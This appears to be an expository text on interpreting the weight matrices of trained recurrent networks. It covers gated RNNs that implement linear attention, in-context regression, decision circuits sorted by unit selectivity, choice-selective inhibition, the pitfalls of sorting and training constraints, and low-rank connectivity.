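Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, applied this design to a much richer mechanism. Attention is the operation that transformers use to combine information from different positions in a sequence. In its linear form, three fixed matrices W_V, W_K and W_Q turn each input vector x_t into a *value* v_t, a *key* k_t and a *query* q_t. The value is the content to store, the key is the address to store it under, and the query is the address to look up. The layer keeps a running table S:

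```
S_t = S_(t-1) + v_t k_t^T
y_t = S_t q_t
```

The product v_t k_t^T is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of the value times the j-th entry of the key. Suppose the first input has value (3, 5) and key (1, 0), and the second has value (2, 4), key (0, 1) and query (1, 0). After the second step,

```
S = 3  2        S q = 3
    5  4              5
```

The output is the value stored under the first key, which matches the query. A key that partly matches the query contributes its value in proportion to the match. Most transformers also apply a nonlinear function called softmax to the matches, and a running table of this kind can't reproduce the effect of softmax exactly.

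### Building attention out of recurrent units

Linear self-attention multiplies its stored table by something computed from the current input, whereas an ordinary recurrent network adds its stored state to the input. Zucchet and colleagues bridged this difference with *gates*, which multiply two weighted sums of the same vector. Their network is

```
h_t = λ ⊙ h_(t-1) + g_in(x_t)
y_t = D g_out(h_t)
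```

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, D is the readout matrix and λ contains one *decay factor* for each hidden unit, the fraction of its previous activity that it keeps. Each unit is connected only to itself, so the recurrent matrix W is diagonal, with the decay factors on the diagonal. Any blocks have to appear in the gate and readout matrices around it.

The hand-built weights work as follows:

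- The input gate multiplies each entry of the value by each entry of the key. It also passes on the query, by multiplying each entry by a constant 1.
- Units with decay 1 forget nothing, so they add up the products of values and keys. Each holds one entry of S.
- Units with decay 0 keep nothing from earlier steps and hold only the current query.
- The output gate multiplies the entries of S by the matching entries of the query, and D adds up the results.

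If the inputs are single numbers, two hidden units are enough. When value, key and query all equal the input, the network runs like this:

| Input | Unit with decay 1 | Unit with decay 0 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 14 | 3 | 42 |

For inputs with four entries, S has 16 entries and the query has four, which makes 20 units. A more compact version needs only 14. The output of the attention layer can also be written as

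```
y_t = W_V (x_1 x_1^T + ... + x_t x_t^T) W_K^T W_Q x_t
```

so the only thing the layer needs from the past is the sum in brackets. This 4 × 4 matrix is symmetric, because the product of the first and second entries of x is the same in either order, and only 10 of its 16 entries are distinct. The construction therefore needs 10 units for the keys and values and four for the query. For input dimension d the total is d(d + 1)/2 + d, provided that W_V is invertible.

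### Comparing the trained weights with the construction

Zucchet and colleagues gave an attention layer random weights and trained a gated recurrent network with 100 hidden units to reproduce the layer's outputs. The inputs were sequences of 32 random vectors with four entries each, and the network never received the same sequence twice. After almost a million training steps, the loss was about 5 × 10^−8.

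Many weights had become zero, probably in part because the training procedure penalised large ones. Removing every hidden unit whose incoming or outgoing weights were all zero left 14 of the 100. Ten of these had decay 1 and four had decay 0, as in the compact construction.

The remaining weights could not be expected to match the construction number by number. Besides the reordering and rescaling described earlier, the network can store the query in any invertible recombination of the four units if the output gate undoes that recombination. Zucchet and colleagues consider recovering the exact weights nearly impossible, so they compared the pattern of zero and non-zero blocks instead.

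They reordered the hidden units and the rows of the gate matrices to make the blocks visible. Nearly everything matched the construction. The units with decay 1 received only products of two input entries, the units with decay 0 received single entries, and most rows of the output gate multiplied one kind of unit by the other. The exceptions were the last three of the 13 rows that remained in the output gate after pruning.

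A single row of the output gate can replace these three. A row with weight vectors m and n computes (m·h)(n·h), and D multiplies this by a number for each output. The three rows therefore contribute h^T K h to an output, where K is a weighted sum of the three matrices m n^T. For all four outputs, K was a multiple of the same matrix, and that matrix was the product of one column and one row. One of the merged row's weight vectors reads only the query units and the other only the key-value units, as in the construction. Merging the rows raised the loss slightly, and some further training brought it back down.

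The analyst has more freedom in some steps of this clean-up than in others. Pruning follows a fixed rule and preserves the network's function. Reordering also preserves the function, but the analyst chooses the order that looks most like the target. This can make a weak pattern look tidier, though it cannot create zeros, change a decay of 0.6 into 1 or reduce 20 units to 14. The merge is the most questionable step, since the researchers looked for it only because three rows did not fit. Still, three arbitrary rows would not normally reduce to one, and the resulting row separates queries from keys and values, which the merge did not guarantee. The count of 14 and its split into ten and four are the best evidence here, because they do not depend on how the rows are arranged.

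### Testing whether the two functions are equal

The blocks can match even if the numbers inside them are wrong, so Zucchet and colleagues used linear regression to predict the products of keys and values from the ten units with decay 1, and the queries from the four units with decay 0. Both regressions left less than one part in ten million of the variance unexplained. Ten units are enough to recover all 16 key-value products because each is a weighted sum of the same ten products of input entries.

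That check shows that the units contain the necessary information, but not that the output gate combines it correctly. To test the combination, Zucchet and colleagues compared the two networks as polynomials. Both networks only add and multiply, so their response to a single input is a polynomial in the entries of that input. Attention multiplies a value, a key and a query, so its polynomial has degree 3. The recurrent network multiplies two sums that can each have degree 2, so its polynomial can have degree 4. The researchers calculated the coefficients of every term up to degree 4 in both polynomials, and the normalised distance between the two lists of coefficients was about 0.0004.

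Two polynomials with the same coefficients agree on every input, including inputs unlike any in the training data. No number of test sequences could establish this for an arbitrary network. But the match here is only approximate, and its errors can grow with the inputs. If the inputs grow tenfold, terms of degree 3 grow a thousandfold and terms of degree 4 ten thousandfold, so any leftover term of degree 4 would eventually dominate.

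The polynomial also describes only one step. One network could store the product of the first two entries of x and multiply it by the current third entry, while another could store the product of the first and third and multiply it by the current second entry. These networks would have the same one-step polynomial but different outputs on longer sequences. Such a mix-up is implausible here because the loss on sequences of 32 inputs is very low. For much longer sequences, the match depends on the decay factors. A unit with decay 0.999 would keep 97% of an input after 32 steps but only 37% after a thousand.

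### Learning a rule from examples in the input

In that experiment, an attention layer supplied the correct outputs, so any successful network had to compute the same function as that layer. Zucchet and colleagues also trained networks on a task whose data did not come from attention. Each sequence contained 12 pairs of three-dimensional vectors x_t and y_t, linked by y_t = M x_t, where M was a new random matrix for every sequence. The network then received another x and had to predict its y. Since the weights no longer change after training, the network has to infer the rule from the examples in its input, which is called *in-context learning*.

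One way to do this is to start with an estimate of zero for M and take one step of gradient descent. With step size η, the new estimate is η times the sum of all y_t x_t^T, and multiplying it by the new x gives the prediction. This is linear self-attention with x as key and query and ηy as value. Earlier theoretical work showed that a single layer of linear self-attention cannot do better on this kind of task than one such step with the best η. For 12 pairs and three input entries, Zucchet and colleagues derived the best η as 1/(12 + 3 − 1/5), or 0.0676.

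The trained recurrent network reached a loss of 0.0945, compared with 0.0947 for the optimal gradient step. Different methods could produce similar losses, so the polynomial is better evidence of which method the network uses. For the first output, the theory predicts only three terms, each the first entry of y times the square of one entry of x, with a coefficient of 0.0676. Averaged over four training runs, the networks' coefficients for these terms were 0.0681 to 0.0682, and those for all other terms were negligible. The coefficient derived on paper was therefore within about 1% of the trained networks' coefficients, a match that is hard to attribute to generous interpretation.

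Later work has repeated the comparison in other linear recurrent networks. Tian, Sushma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in the Recurrent State*, designed a layer that reads x_t, y_t and the next x together and stores the products in a matrix. For d-dimensional inputs, the number of trainable weights in this layer grows with d², compared with d⁴ in Zucchet and colleagues' construction. Training from random weights gave a loss of 0.206, compared with 0.207 for an exact gradient step, and the trained weights resembled the constructed ones. A step of the Newton–Raphson method, which takes the curvature of the loss into account, would have given 0.114, so the network was not simply using the best available one-step method. But Tian and colleagues had designed the layer around gradient descent, so the match is less surprising than in Zucchet and colleagues' more general network.

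In *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a one-layer version of Mamba, a *state-space model*. State-space models are recurrent networks with a linear state update, and developers use them as an alternative to transformers. In Mamba, the matrix B writes the inputs x into the state and the matrix C reads them out. Many pairs of B and C give the same outputs, so the researchers predicted the form of the product C^T B. They proved that under certain assumptions training turns this product into a multiple of the identity matrix. In a small experiment with 80-dimensional states, the product was diagonal, as expected.

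This model's memory fades, so after 50 examples the first counts about half as much as the last. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a variant of online gradient descent, which updates an estimate after every example, and contrast it with attention, which weights all examples equally. Their result supports the prediction of how the model reads and writes its state, but because they fixed the decay factor before training, it does not show that training would produce a fading memory.

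The correct prediction for the decay depends on how the task is scored. In Zucchet and colleagues' task, the network answers once, after all 12 pairs, so it has no reason to favour recent ones and the decay should be 1. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, analysed a version in which the model has to answer after every example and all its errors count. A long memory averages out more noise but works poorly at the start, when there are few examples to fill it. Among models whose weighting depends only on an example's age, an exponentially fading memory gives the lowest total error over long sequences. A researcher who expected a decay of 1 in that setting could wrongly conclude that a well-trained network had failed to learn the task.

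### Solutions that training does not find

A hand-built network proves that an architecture can implement a solution, but training may still fail to find it. Zucchet and colleagues found that their gated networks needed roughly twice the minimum number of hidden units to reproduce the attention layer reliably. The extra units apparently help during training, though pruning can remove them afterwards.

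The gap was larger for long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older, widely used type of recurrent network. A single LSTM layer can implement linear self-attention. Its input gate can multiply keys by values, its memory can accumulate the products, and its output gate can apply the query. This requires a very specific configuration, in which the S-shaped activation functions operate where they are almost straight, and training did not find it. The LSTMs performed about as well as gated recurrent units (GRUs), a related architecture that cannot implement linear self-attention.

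Tian and colleagues trained a layer that reads three neighbouring elements at a time. Training failed when they widened this window to four or five, and the loss rose from 0.206 to 0.836, even though the wider layer could still implement the solution by setting the weights for the extra elements to zero.

In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) built an LSTM with three hidden units that recognises strings of any number of a's followed by the same number of b's. One entry of its memory goes up by 1 for each a and down by 1 for each b. They then trained networks of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings. The best was trained on strings with up to 21 a's and handled strings with up to 72 correctly, but failed at 73 because its count was slightly off. They traced this failure to the training objective.

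The hand-built LSTM needs some weights of 127 or more to keep its count exact, and common regularisation methods penalise weights that large heavily. Without a penalty, a network can fit chance patterns in the training sample and reach a slightly lower loss than the correct network. Lan and colleagues found that the correct weights scored better than nearby weights only when the objective included the number of bits needed to write the weights down. Gradient descent cannot minimise that objective directly, and they could examine only small slices of the space of possible weights. Even so, their result suggests that more training or better starting weights would not necessarily have helped.

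### The influence of a known target

Knowing the mechanism in advance makes a trained weight matrix much easier to interpret. Zucchet and colleagues knew to look for ten units that accumulate products and four that hold a query. Without that knowledge, they could still have seen the 14 units and their blocks, but they would have had to come up with attention as the explanation. Success with a known mechanism is therefore weak evidence that the same methods would reveal an unknown one.

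Sometimes the known target is a formula for the outputs. In *From Markov to Laplace*, Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) trained Mamba to predict the next symbol in random sequences where each symbol's probability depends only on the previous few. The best prediction comes from counting what followed those same few symbols earlier in the sequence and adding a small constant to each count. A single-layer Mamba closely matched the resulting probabilities. Because this match does not show how the network keeps the counts, Bondaschi and colleagues also wrote down weights that would keep them and removed parts of the architecture. Mamba failed without its convolution, which combines a few neighbouring inputs, while a simplified version that kept the convolution succeeded.

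A network can perform well without using the expected mechanism. When Zucchet and colleagues tested several architectures on the regression task, the GRU did best, although it is the only one that cannot implement attention.

A network trained on an associative recall task learned a different mechanism from the expected one. The network received eight pairs of symbols, each a cue and an answer, and then had to output the answer for one of the cues. Linear self-attention can solve this by storing each answer under its cue, which would take 72 hidden units. The trained network represented each cue as a number. One unit for each possible answer stored the number of the cue paired with it, and a unit with decay 0 held the number of the current cue. The output gate then computed the negative of the squared difference between the current number and each stored one. The result is zero for the correct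 answer and negative for all others, so the correct answer gets the highest score. This method needs only nine units, and it works because each symbol appears in just one pair.

In a variant of the network, the current input multiplies the stored values directly. This variant came closer to attention but stored an extra negative entry for each pair. The paper's main text describes the trained networks' algorithm for this task as similar to linear self-attention, which is fair for the variant but hardly for the nine-unit solution.

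## Sorting the matrix by what each unit responds to

Zucchet and colleagues arranged their trained weights to match a design they had written down. Without such a design, a researcher can order the units by their activity. The researcher runs the trained network on many trials, records every hidden unit and calculates each unit's *selectivity*, meaning how differently it responds to different inputs or choices. The researcher then reorders the rows and columns of W so that units with similar selectivity are next to each other, and looks for blocks of positive and negative weights. If the units respond to a continuous quantity, such as the direction an animal's head is facing, sorting them by preferred value usually gives a diagonal band instead of blocks.

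### Choosing the stronger of two signals

Song and colleagues applied this method to a task based on experiments in which monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots is moving. The network receives two noisy inputs, one for each choice, and has to raise the output that corresponds to the stronger one. Each network had 100 ReLU units. The researchers aimed for about 85% accuracy to match the monkeys' performance. The training target specified only the decision, so nothing explicitly required the network to add up evidence over time.

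They measured each unit's selectivity with the index

```
d' = (μ_1 - μ_2) / sqrt((σ_1² + σ_2²) / 2)
```

where μ_1 and σ_1² are the mean and variance of the unit's activity during the stimulus on trials that ended in choice 1, and μ_2 and σ_2² are the same for choice 2. A unit that averages 3 before choice 1 and 1 before choice 2, with a variance of 1 in both cases, has a d' of 2. Multiplying a unit's activity by ten leaves d' unchanged. Rescaling ReLU units therefore doesn't affect the sorted order, although it does affect how strong the weights look.

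Song and colleagues trained three networks under different constraints and displayed the 25 most selective units of each. In the networks that followed Dale's principle, they sorted the excitatory and inhibitory units separately.

| Constraint | Pattern in the sorted matrix |
|---|---|
| No self-connections | Strong excitation between units with similar d', strong inhibition between units with different d' |
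| Also Dale's principle, with 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory units | Less excitation between the two choice groups, which interact mainly through inhibitory units |
| Also separate input and output groups, with no direct excitation between them | Similar separation, imposed before training |

The first matrix has the same blocks as the four-unit winner-takes-all circuit. Its input weights also fit that circuit, because each signal excites one group and inhibits the other. In the second network, every unit started out connected to all the others, and both signals reached both groups. Training separated the two groups' inputs and outputs and weakened the excitation between them. The third network also learned the task, so separate groups are enough for the task, but this does not show that the second network depends on them.

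Unconstrained training does not always produce such blocks, as Wang and colleagues' unconstrained network showed on a very similar task.

### From the blocks to an algorithm

The blocks suggest that each group accumulates evidence for one choice and suppresses the other group. To see what this would require, we can treat each group as a single unit with activity a or b. Let s be the total weight a group receives from itself and c the total it receives from the other group, including any effect that passes through inhibitory units. At each step, activity moves a fraction α of the way towards its new value. While both groups are active,

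```
change in a - b  =  α [ (s - c - 1)(a - b) + (input 1 - input 2) ]
change in a + b  =  α [ (s + c - 1)(a + b) + (input 1 + input 2) ]
```

Suppose s is 0.6 and c is −0.4. The first term in the upper equation is then zero, so the gap between the groups adds up the differences between the inputs. If α is 0.2, as in Song and colleagues' training, and the inputs average 1.1 and 0.9, the gap grows by an average of 0.04 per step and reaches about 0.8 after 20 steps, while much of the noise cancels out. The sum of the two activities settles near 2.5, so the part that both inputs share does not keep building up.

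Weights with the same signs but different sizes can implement different algorithms. If s − c is 0.8, the gap shrinks by 4% per step and the network forgets early evidence. If s − c is 1.2, the gap grows by 4% per step even without new evidence, so the first few inputs have the most influence. A sorted matrix makes the signs easy to see, but whether the gap shrinks or grows depends on sums over many weights. The blocks are therefore better evidence for competition than for accumulation.

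Song and colleagues' evidence for accumulation comes mainly from behaviour. In a version of the task where stimulus length varied, longer stimuli clearly improved accuracy on difficult trials but made little difference on easy ones. The training procedure also encouraged accumulation by including a term that stopped error gradients from fading as they passed back through time. Song and colleagues explain that this term favours networks that integrate their inputs for a long time before choosing.

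### Choice-selective inhibition

Many models of decision-making contain a single pool of inhibitory neurons that suppresses the neurons for both choices equally. Roach, Churchland and Engel (2023), in *Choice selective inhibition drives stability and competition in decision circuits*, examined whether training produces such a pool. They trained 150 networks, each with 100 excitatory and 25 inhibitory units, to choose the stronger of two inputs. They tested each unit for selectivity by measuring how well its activity just after the stimulus predicted the network's choice, then comparing the result with those from 150 random shuffles of the choices. On average, 87% of inhibitory units and 72% of excitatory units were selective.

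They also measured how far connections favour units with the same preference. If w+ is the average strength of connections between selective units that prefer the same choice, and w− is the average between units that prefer opposite choices, then

```
γ = (w+ - w-) / (w+ + w-)
```

A value of 1 means that all connections are between units with the same preference, −1 means that all are between units with opposite preferences, and 0 means that there is no difference between the two kinds. The last column below converts the average γ into a ratio of strengths.

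| Connections | Average γ | Same preference : opposite preference |
|---|---|---|
| Excitatory to excitatory | 0.59 | 3.9 : 1 |
| Excitatory to inhibitory | 0.39 | 2.3 : 1 |
| Inhibitory to excitatory | 0.004 | 1 : 1 |
| Inhibitory to inhibitory | −0.005 | 1 : 1 |

The inhibitory units therefore respond selectively, but on average they inhibit both groups about equally. In a typical network, the inhibitory units that prefer choice 1 do not mainly suppress the units that prefer choice 2, even though their selectivity alone might suggest it.

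Equal inhibition can still support competition. It lowers s and c by the same amount, so it cancels out of the equation for the gap but reduces the sum. Excitation within each group makes the gap grow, while the shared inhibition limits total activity until the weaker group falls silent.

Individual networks deviated slightly from this average. In some, inhibitory units mainly suppressed excitatory units with the opposite preference, which increases s − c, while in others they mainly suppressed those with their own preference, which decreases it. Networks with more specific excitation tended to be of the second kind, with a correlation of 0.53. We would expect this if s − c has to stay within a limited range for the network to perform the task.

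Roach and colleagues had predicted this relationship from a simplified model of the circuit. When inhibition was unselective, the model could make and remember decisions only within a narrow range of excitatory specificity. When inhibitory units targeted the opposite group, decisions were faster but less accurate, and the model sometimes chose before the stimulus arrived. When they targeted their own group, decisions were slower and more accurate, but more trials ended without a decision.

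Inhibition also has to keep strongly connected excitatory units from driving each other's activity too high. The sorted matrix alone does not show whether this role or competition dominated in the trained networks. To find out, Roach and colleagues added the same constant input to all inhibitory units during the stimulus. Decisions became slower and more accurate, and fewer trials ended in a decision. In the simplified model, this happens when inhibition mainly stabilises the circuit. If inhibition had mainly driven competition, strengthening it should have made decisions faster.

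### An inhibitory core

Units can also be grouped by the sign of their outgoing connections alone. *Random Matrix Theory of Sparse Neuronal Networks with Heterogeneous Timescales* (Chotibut, Evnin and Horinouchi, 2025) does this with networks from an earlier study of working memory. Each network had 160 excitatory and 40 inhibitory units. It received two cues, each +1 or −1, separated by a 250-millisecond delay, and its output had to indicate whether they matched.

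Of about 32,000 possible excitatory connections, an average of only 7 to 72 survived training across 50 networks, depending on how much noise the networks received during training. Inhibitory connections were also sparse but far more common. About 10–14% of those between inhibitory units survived, as did 17–20% of those from inhibitory to excitatory units. In networks trained without noise, this comes to roughly 1,470 inhibitory connections and 9 excitatory ones.

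If we round the few excitatory weights to zero, part of the algorithm follows directly from W. The inhibitory units receive signals only from one another and from outside the network, so their activity depends on a 40 × 40 block of weights. The 160 excitatory units receive signals from this inhibitory core but send nothing back. They can contribute to the output, and each briefly retains some of its own past activity, but any longer memory has to be in the core.

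Chotibut and colleagues describe this memory as a set of stable states. The first cue sends the network to one of two states, and the second sends it to one of four, which together represent every combination of cues. Inhibition can maintain such states without excitation because these networks use a sigmoid activation function, which leaves a unit half active when it receives no input. Units that strongly inhibit one another can then settle into different patterns of high and low activity.

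The analysis does not establish whether the core contains separate groups for different cues, because it did not sort the units by selectivity. The non-zero inhibitory weights followed a normal distribution, and the number of connections per unit was close to what random placement would produce. Neither result rules out such groups, because a histogram of weights looks the same however the entries are arranged, and units can have a random-looking number of connections even if those connections follow a pattern.

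### Similar blocks in a network that keeps switching

Winner-takes-all blocks can also appear in a network that never settles on a winner. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained ReLU networks to imitate *hidden Markov models*. These are random processes that move between hidden states and produce a symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on the current state. The simplest one in the study had two states and a 5% chance of switching at each step. One state produced the first of three symbols 99% of the time, and the other produced the third just as often. The networks received random noise and had to turn it into sequences with the same statistics as the hidden Markov model's output.

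Without noise, the network's activity settled at a single fixed point rather than one for each hidden state. With noise, it moved around a loop. It lingered in one region, crossed quickly to another, lingered there and then returned. Each of these two regions corresponded to one of the two common symbols.

Torre and colleagues grouped the units by when they became active along this loop. They found two sets of three "kick neurons", one set for each direction of travel. While the activity stays in one region, the total input to the corresponding set is strongly negative, so ReLU keeps these units silent. Near the edge of the region, their input approaches zero, and a little noise can then activate them and start the crossing. Two larger groups, comprising about 70 units, accumulate the noise that brings the activity to the edge.

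The signed connections among these groups were

```
                         from set A   from set B   from group A   from group B
to kick set A                +            -             +              -
to kick set B                -            +             -              +
to accumulating group A                                 +              -
to accumulating group B                                 -              +
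```

The blank entries are connections not included in the paper's circuit diagram. Both the kick sets and the accumulating groups have the block pattern of Song and colleagues' unconstrained decision network, but here the dominant group helps trigger the next switch. We therefore cannot tell from the signs within these blocks whether a network holds a decision or keeps alternating. That must depend on the sizes of the weights and on the network's other connections.

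Torre and colleagues tested the proposed roles by changing the activity directly. Silencing a set of kick neurons, or removing the noise that reached them through the matching larger group, trapped the activity in its current region. Doubling either one made the activity overshoot the next region. Similar changes to units outside the accumulating groups did not stop the switching. These results are much stronger evidence for the kick neurons' role than the blocks alone.

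The same sign pattern appeared in networks that imitated chains of three, four and five states. A network trained on three fully connected states had three sets of kick neurons that inhibited one another. The researchers identified new accumulating groups in that network for each pair of slow regions. This makes a matching pattern easier to find, so this case is less convincing than the two-state one.

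### How sorting can produce blocks by itself

A unit's activity depends on the connections it receives, so sorting units by activity also partly sorts the connections. Suppose unit j is more active on choice 1 and excites unit i. Unit i will then tend to be more active on choice 1 too, so sorting will place the two near each other and the positive weight will fall within a group. An inhibitory connection tends to give its target the opposite preference, so the negative weight will fall between groups. Even an untrained random network should therefore show some block structure after sorting.

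We can estimate the size of this effect for a linear network whose activity has settled. Let d_i be the difference in unit i's average activity between the two choices, and u_i the part that comes directly from the input. Then

```
d_i = u_i + W_i1 d_1 + W_i2 d_2 + ... + W_iN d_N
```

If the weights are random with mean zero and variance v, the expected weight from unit j to unit i after sorting is roughly v z_i z_j, where z_i is d_i divided by the standard deviation of d across units. The expected weight is positive between units with the same preference and negative between units with opposite preferences.

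If selectivities are normally distributed, 100 units whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.09 would have an average weight of about +0.005 within groups and −0.005 between them. These averages would vary randomly by only about 0.001, so a statistical test would find highly significant blocks even in an untrained network. Displaying only the 25 most selective units would raise the averages to about 0.02, nearly a quarter of the typical size of a weight. Song and colleagues describe the excitation and inhibition in their first matrix as strong, so this effect probably does not explain all of that structure, but the blocks still need to be compared with a baseline other than zero.

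The most direct control is to run the untrained network on the same trials, sort its units by their own selectivities and measure the blocks in its weight matrix. The untrained network's choices may be meaningless, so the trials can be grouped by which input was stronger. Applying the trained network's order to the starting weights would instead test whether the groups existed before training.

Shuffling the choice labels shows how selective a unit might look by chance, but it does not test the blocks. Shuffling the units' positions in W tests the blocks only against an average of zero, and the random network above would also pass that test. Held-out trials can show whether a unit's selectivity was a fluke of the trials used to calculate it, but they cannot remove the circularity, because the same connections affect the units on every trial.

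Song and colleagues compared the trained networks with their dense starting connectivity, and this comparison supports the claim that training weakened the excitation between groups. They do not report results for an untrained matrix sorted by its own selectivities, for shuffled labels or for held-out trials. Roach and colleagues shuffled the choice labels to identify selective units and shuffled the networks to test correlations between different kinds of connection. They give no γ for untrained networks in their main text.

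Without that baseline, some of their values are hard to interpret. The inhibitory units received no external input, so one that was more active on choice 1 almost certainly received more excitation from units that also preferred choice 1. After selecting such units, Roach and colleagues were almost certain to find a positive γ for connections from excitatory to inhibitory units. For connections from inhibitory to excitatory units, sorting should push γ below zero, because inhibition gives its target the opposite preference. The measured average was almost exactly zero, so either sorting had a small effect in these networks or learned connections cancelled it.

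The inhibitory core avoids this problem because the sign of each unit's outgoing weights was fixed before training, so its empty excitatory columns cannot result from sorting by activity. Torre and colleagues chose their groups by activity, but their interventions separately test what those groups do.

Sorting also assumes that each unit has one stable preference. Song and colleagues trained another network to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a context signal, and many of its units responded to mixtures of motion, colour and choice. Another network compared two frequencies presented three seconds apart. The higher the first frequency was, the more active some of its units were during the first stimulus and the less active they were during the second. Such a unit could be placed at opposite ends of the matrix depending on which stimulus period was used to measure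 its selectivity.

### What the training set-up contributes

Constraints can also leave patterns in W that look learned. Dale's principle gives each column a single sign, but it can produce many zeros too. Jarne and Caruso (2022), in *Effect in the spectra of eigenvalues and dynamics of RNNs*, trained networks to compute AND, OR and XOR from two input pulses. Training under the sign constraint set a large share of the weights to zero, even without a penalty on the weights.

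These zeros arise because a weight that would otherwise change sign has to stop at zero. In Song and colleagues' implementation, the size of each weight is max(0, p), where p is the number that training adjusts. Once p is negative, small changes to it no longer affect the output, so there is no gradient to bring the connection back. A connection may therefore be missing because training would have reversed its sign, rather than because the task does not need it.

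The constraint alone does not explain the inhibitory core. It applies to excitatory and inhibitory weights alike, but fewer than 1% of the excitatory ones survived, compared with 10–20% of the inhibitory ones. The task, the activation function or some other part of the training procedure must have affected the two types differently, and statistics of the final weights cannot show which.

A sparsity penalty also produces zeros. The common L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, so it pulls every non-zero weight towards zero with the same force, whatever its size. A weight stays non-zero only if it reduces the error enough to offset this pull. Song and colleagues' framework includes such a penalty as an option, and Roach and colleagues used one.

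The penalty can make groups look more separate without changing much about what they do. If average weights are 0.04 within groups and 0.02 between them, γ is 0.33. Subtracting 0.01 from both raises γ to 0.5, although the difference between them is still 0.02. Roach and colleagues also penalised activity, and they suggest this may help explain why a larger fraction of units was selective than in animal experiments. They report that training settings strongly affected the resulting circuits.

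The starting weights matter as well. Roach and colleagues drew them from a gamma distribution so skewed that about 80% of the weights between excitatory units began below 0.001, although the average was almost 0.02. A few strong connections therefore dominated the network before any learning. Each tended to make its target respond like its source, so γ for these connections could already have been well above zero.

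In Jarne and Caruso's trained networks, most of the eigenvalues reflected the starting matrix rather than the task the network had learned. A few large eigenvalues were associated with the task. When the starting weights came from a normal distribution, the rest filled a disc with a radius of about 0.29. When training started from a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths, they formed a ring with an outer radius of about 0.61. These radii were similar for all three tasks and did not depend on the proportion of excitatory units.

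Training the same kind of network under different constraints can help separate these influences. Song and colleagues found choice groups both with and without Dale's principle, so the sign constraint did not create them. But the route through inhibitory units appeared only with the constraint, which prevents excitatory units from inhibiting the other group directly.

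## Describing the matrix by a few underlying patterns

Sorting the rows and columns works when the units fall into groups. In many trained networks, though, units respond to mixtures of several task variables, and no ordering gives clean blocks. Such a matrix can still be described briefly if it is a sum of a few *patterns*, each the product of one column and one row of numbers. The smallest number of patterns that add up to a matrix is its *rank*, and a matrix whose rank is small for its size is *low-rank*. With 1,000 hidden units, W has a million entries, while each pattern takes 2,000 numbers to describe.

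The four-unit winner-takes-all network has a single pattern. If u is the column (1, −1, 1, −1) and v the row (2, −2, 2, −2), then the entry in row i and column j is u_i v_j / 4, which gives every +0.5 and −0.5 in the matrix. Changing u to (1, 1, −1, −1) gives another matrix with eight entries of each kind:

```
u = (1, -1, 1, -1)           u = (1, 1, -1, -1)

+0.5 -0.5 +0.5 -0.5          +0.5 -0.5 +0.5 -0.5
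-0.5 +0.5 -0.5 +0.5          +0.5 -0.5 +0.5 -0.5
+0.5 -0.5 +0.5 -0.5          -0.5 +0.5 -0.5 +0.5
-0.5 +0.5 -0.5 +0.5          -0.5 +0.5 -0.5 +0.5
```

Suppose both networks have linear units and start from (1, 0.2, 1, 0.2). After the first step, the left matrix doubles the activity at every step, while the right matrix reduces it to zero at the second step. The weights have the same sizes in both, so the difference must come from how v relates to u.

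### One pattern in a linear network

Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, work through this case for a linear network of N units with W = u v^T / N. An input x reaches the units through a vector of weights m, and the output reads them through a vector z. Time runs continuously, and without input or recurrent connections each unit's activity decays with a time constant of 1:

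```
dh/dt = -h + u (v·h)/N + m x
y     = (z·h)/N
```

The term (v·h)/N is a single number, the average of the activities weighted by v. The recurrent connections compress the whole hidden state into this number and send it back out along u. The input arrives along m. If the network starts from zero, nothing pushes its activity in any other direction, so the hidden state stays in the plane spanned by m and u. We can therefore write it as h = κ_m m + κ_u u, and substituting this into the equations gives

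```
dκ_m/dt = -κ_m + x
dκ_u/dt = -κ_u + σ_vm κ_m + σ_vu κ_u
y       =  σ_zm κ_m + σ_zu κ_u
```

Each σ is an *overlap*, the averaged product of two weight vectors. For example, σ_vu is (v_1 u_1 + ... + v_N u_N)/N. It measures how strongly the recurrent loop feeds back on itself, and σ_vm measures how strongly the input enters the loop. The other two measure how much of the loop's activity and of the input itself reaches the output. These four numbers determine the network's response to every input, however many units it has. Ger and Barak call them "loss-visible", because the remaining overlaps and the lengths of the vectors affect only how the network learns.

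Once the input has stopped and κ_m has died away, the second equation becomes

```
dκ_u/dt = -(1 - σ_vu) κ_u
```

When the overlap between v and u is 0.9, the decay rate falls from 1 to 0.1, so the memory lasts ten times as long.

| Overlap of v and u | Time constant of the memory | Activity left after 10 units of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 37% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 90% |
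| 1 | infinite | 100% |

If the overlap is above 1, the activity grows without limit. The overlap plays the same role as the difference s − c in the two-group decision circuit. Making every entry of v 10% larger raises an overlap of 0.9 to 0.99 and lengthens the memory another tenfold, though a picture of the matrix would look almost the same.

In a network of 1,000 units where the entries of u and v are around 1, each recurrent weight is about 0.001, and no single connection holds the memory. For a matrix with one pattern, the overlap of v and u equals the sum of the self-connections, because the diagonal entries of W are u_i v_i / N. In the four-unit matrices above, the diagonal sums to 2 in the left matrix and 0 in the right one.

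### Several patterns and changing gains

A matrix with several patterns works in much the same way. Activity that starts from zero stays in the space spanned by the input vectors and the columns u_1, u_2 and so on, and each pattern has a number κ that describes how active it is. The overlap of v_1 with u_2 measures how strongly the second pattern drives the first. Suppose that each of two patterns has an overlap of 1 with itself, that the first drives the second with an overlap of +0.5, and that the second drives the first with −0.5. The two patterns then rise and fall in turn without fading, completing a cycle about every 12.6 time constants, without any rhythmic input.

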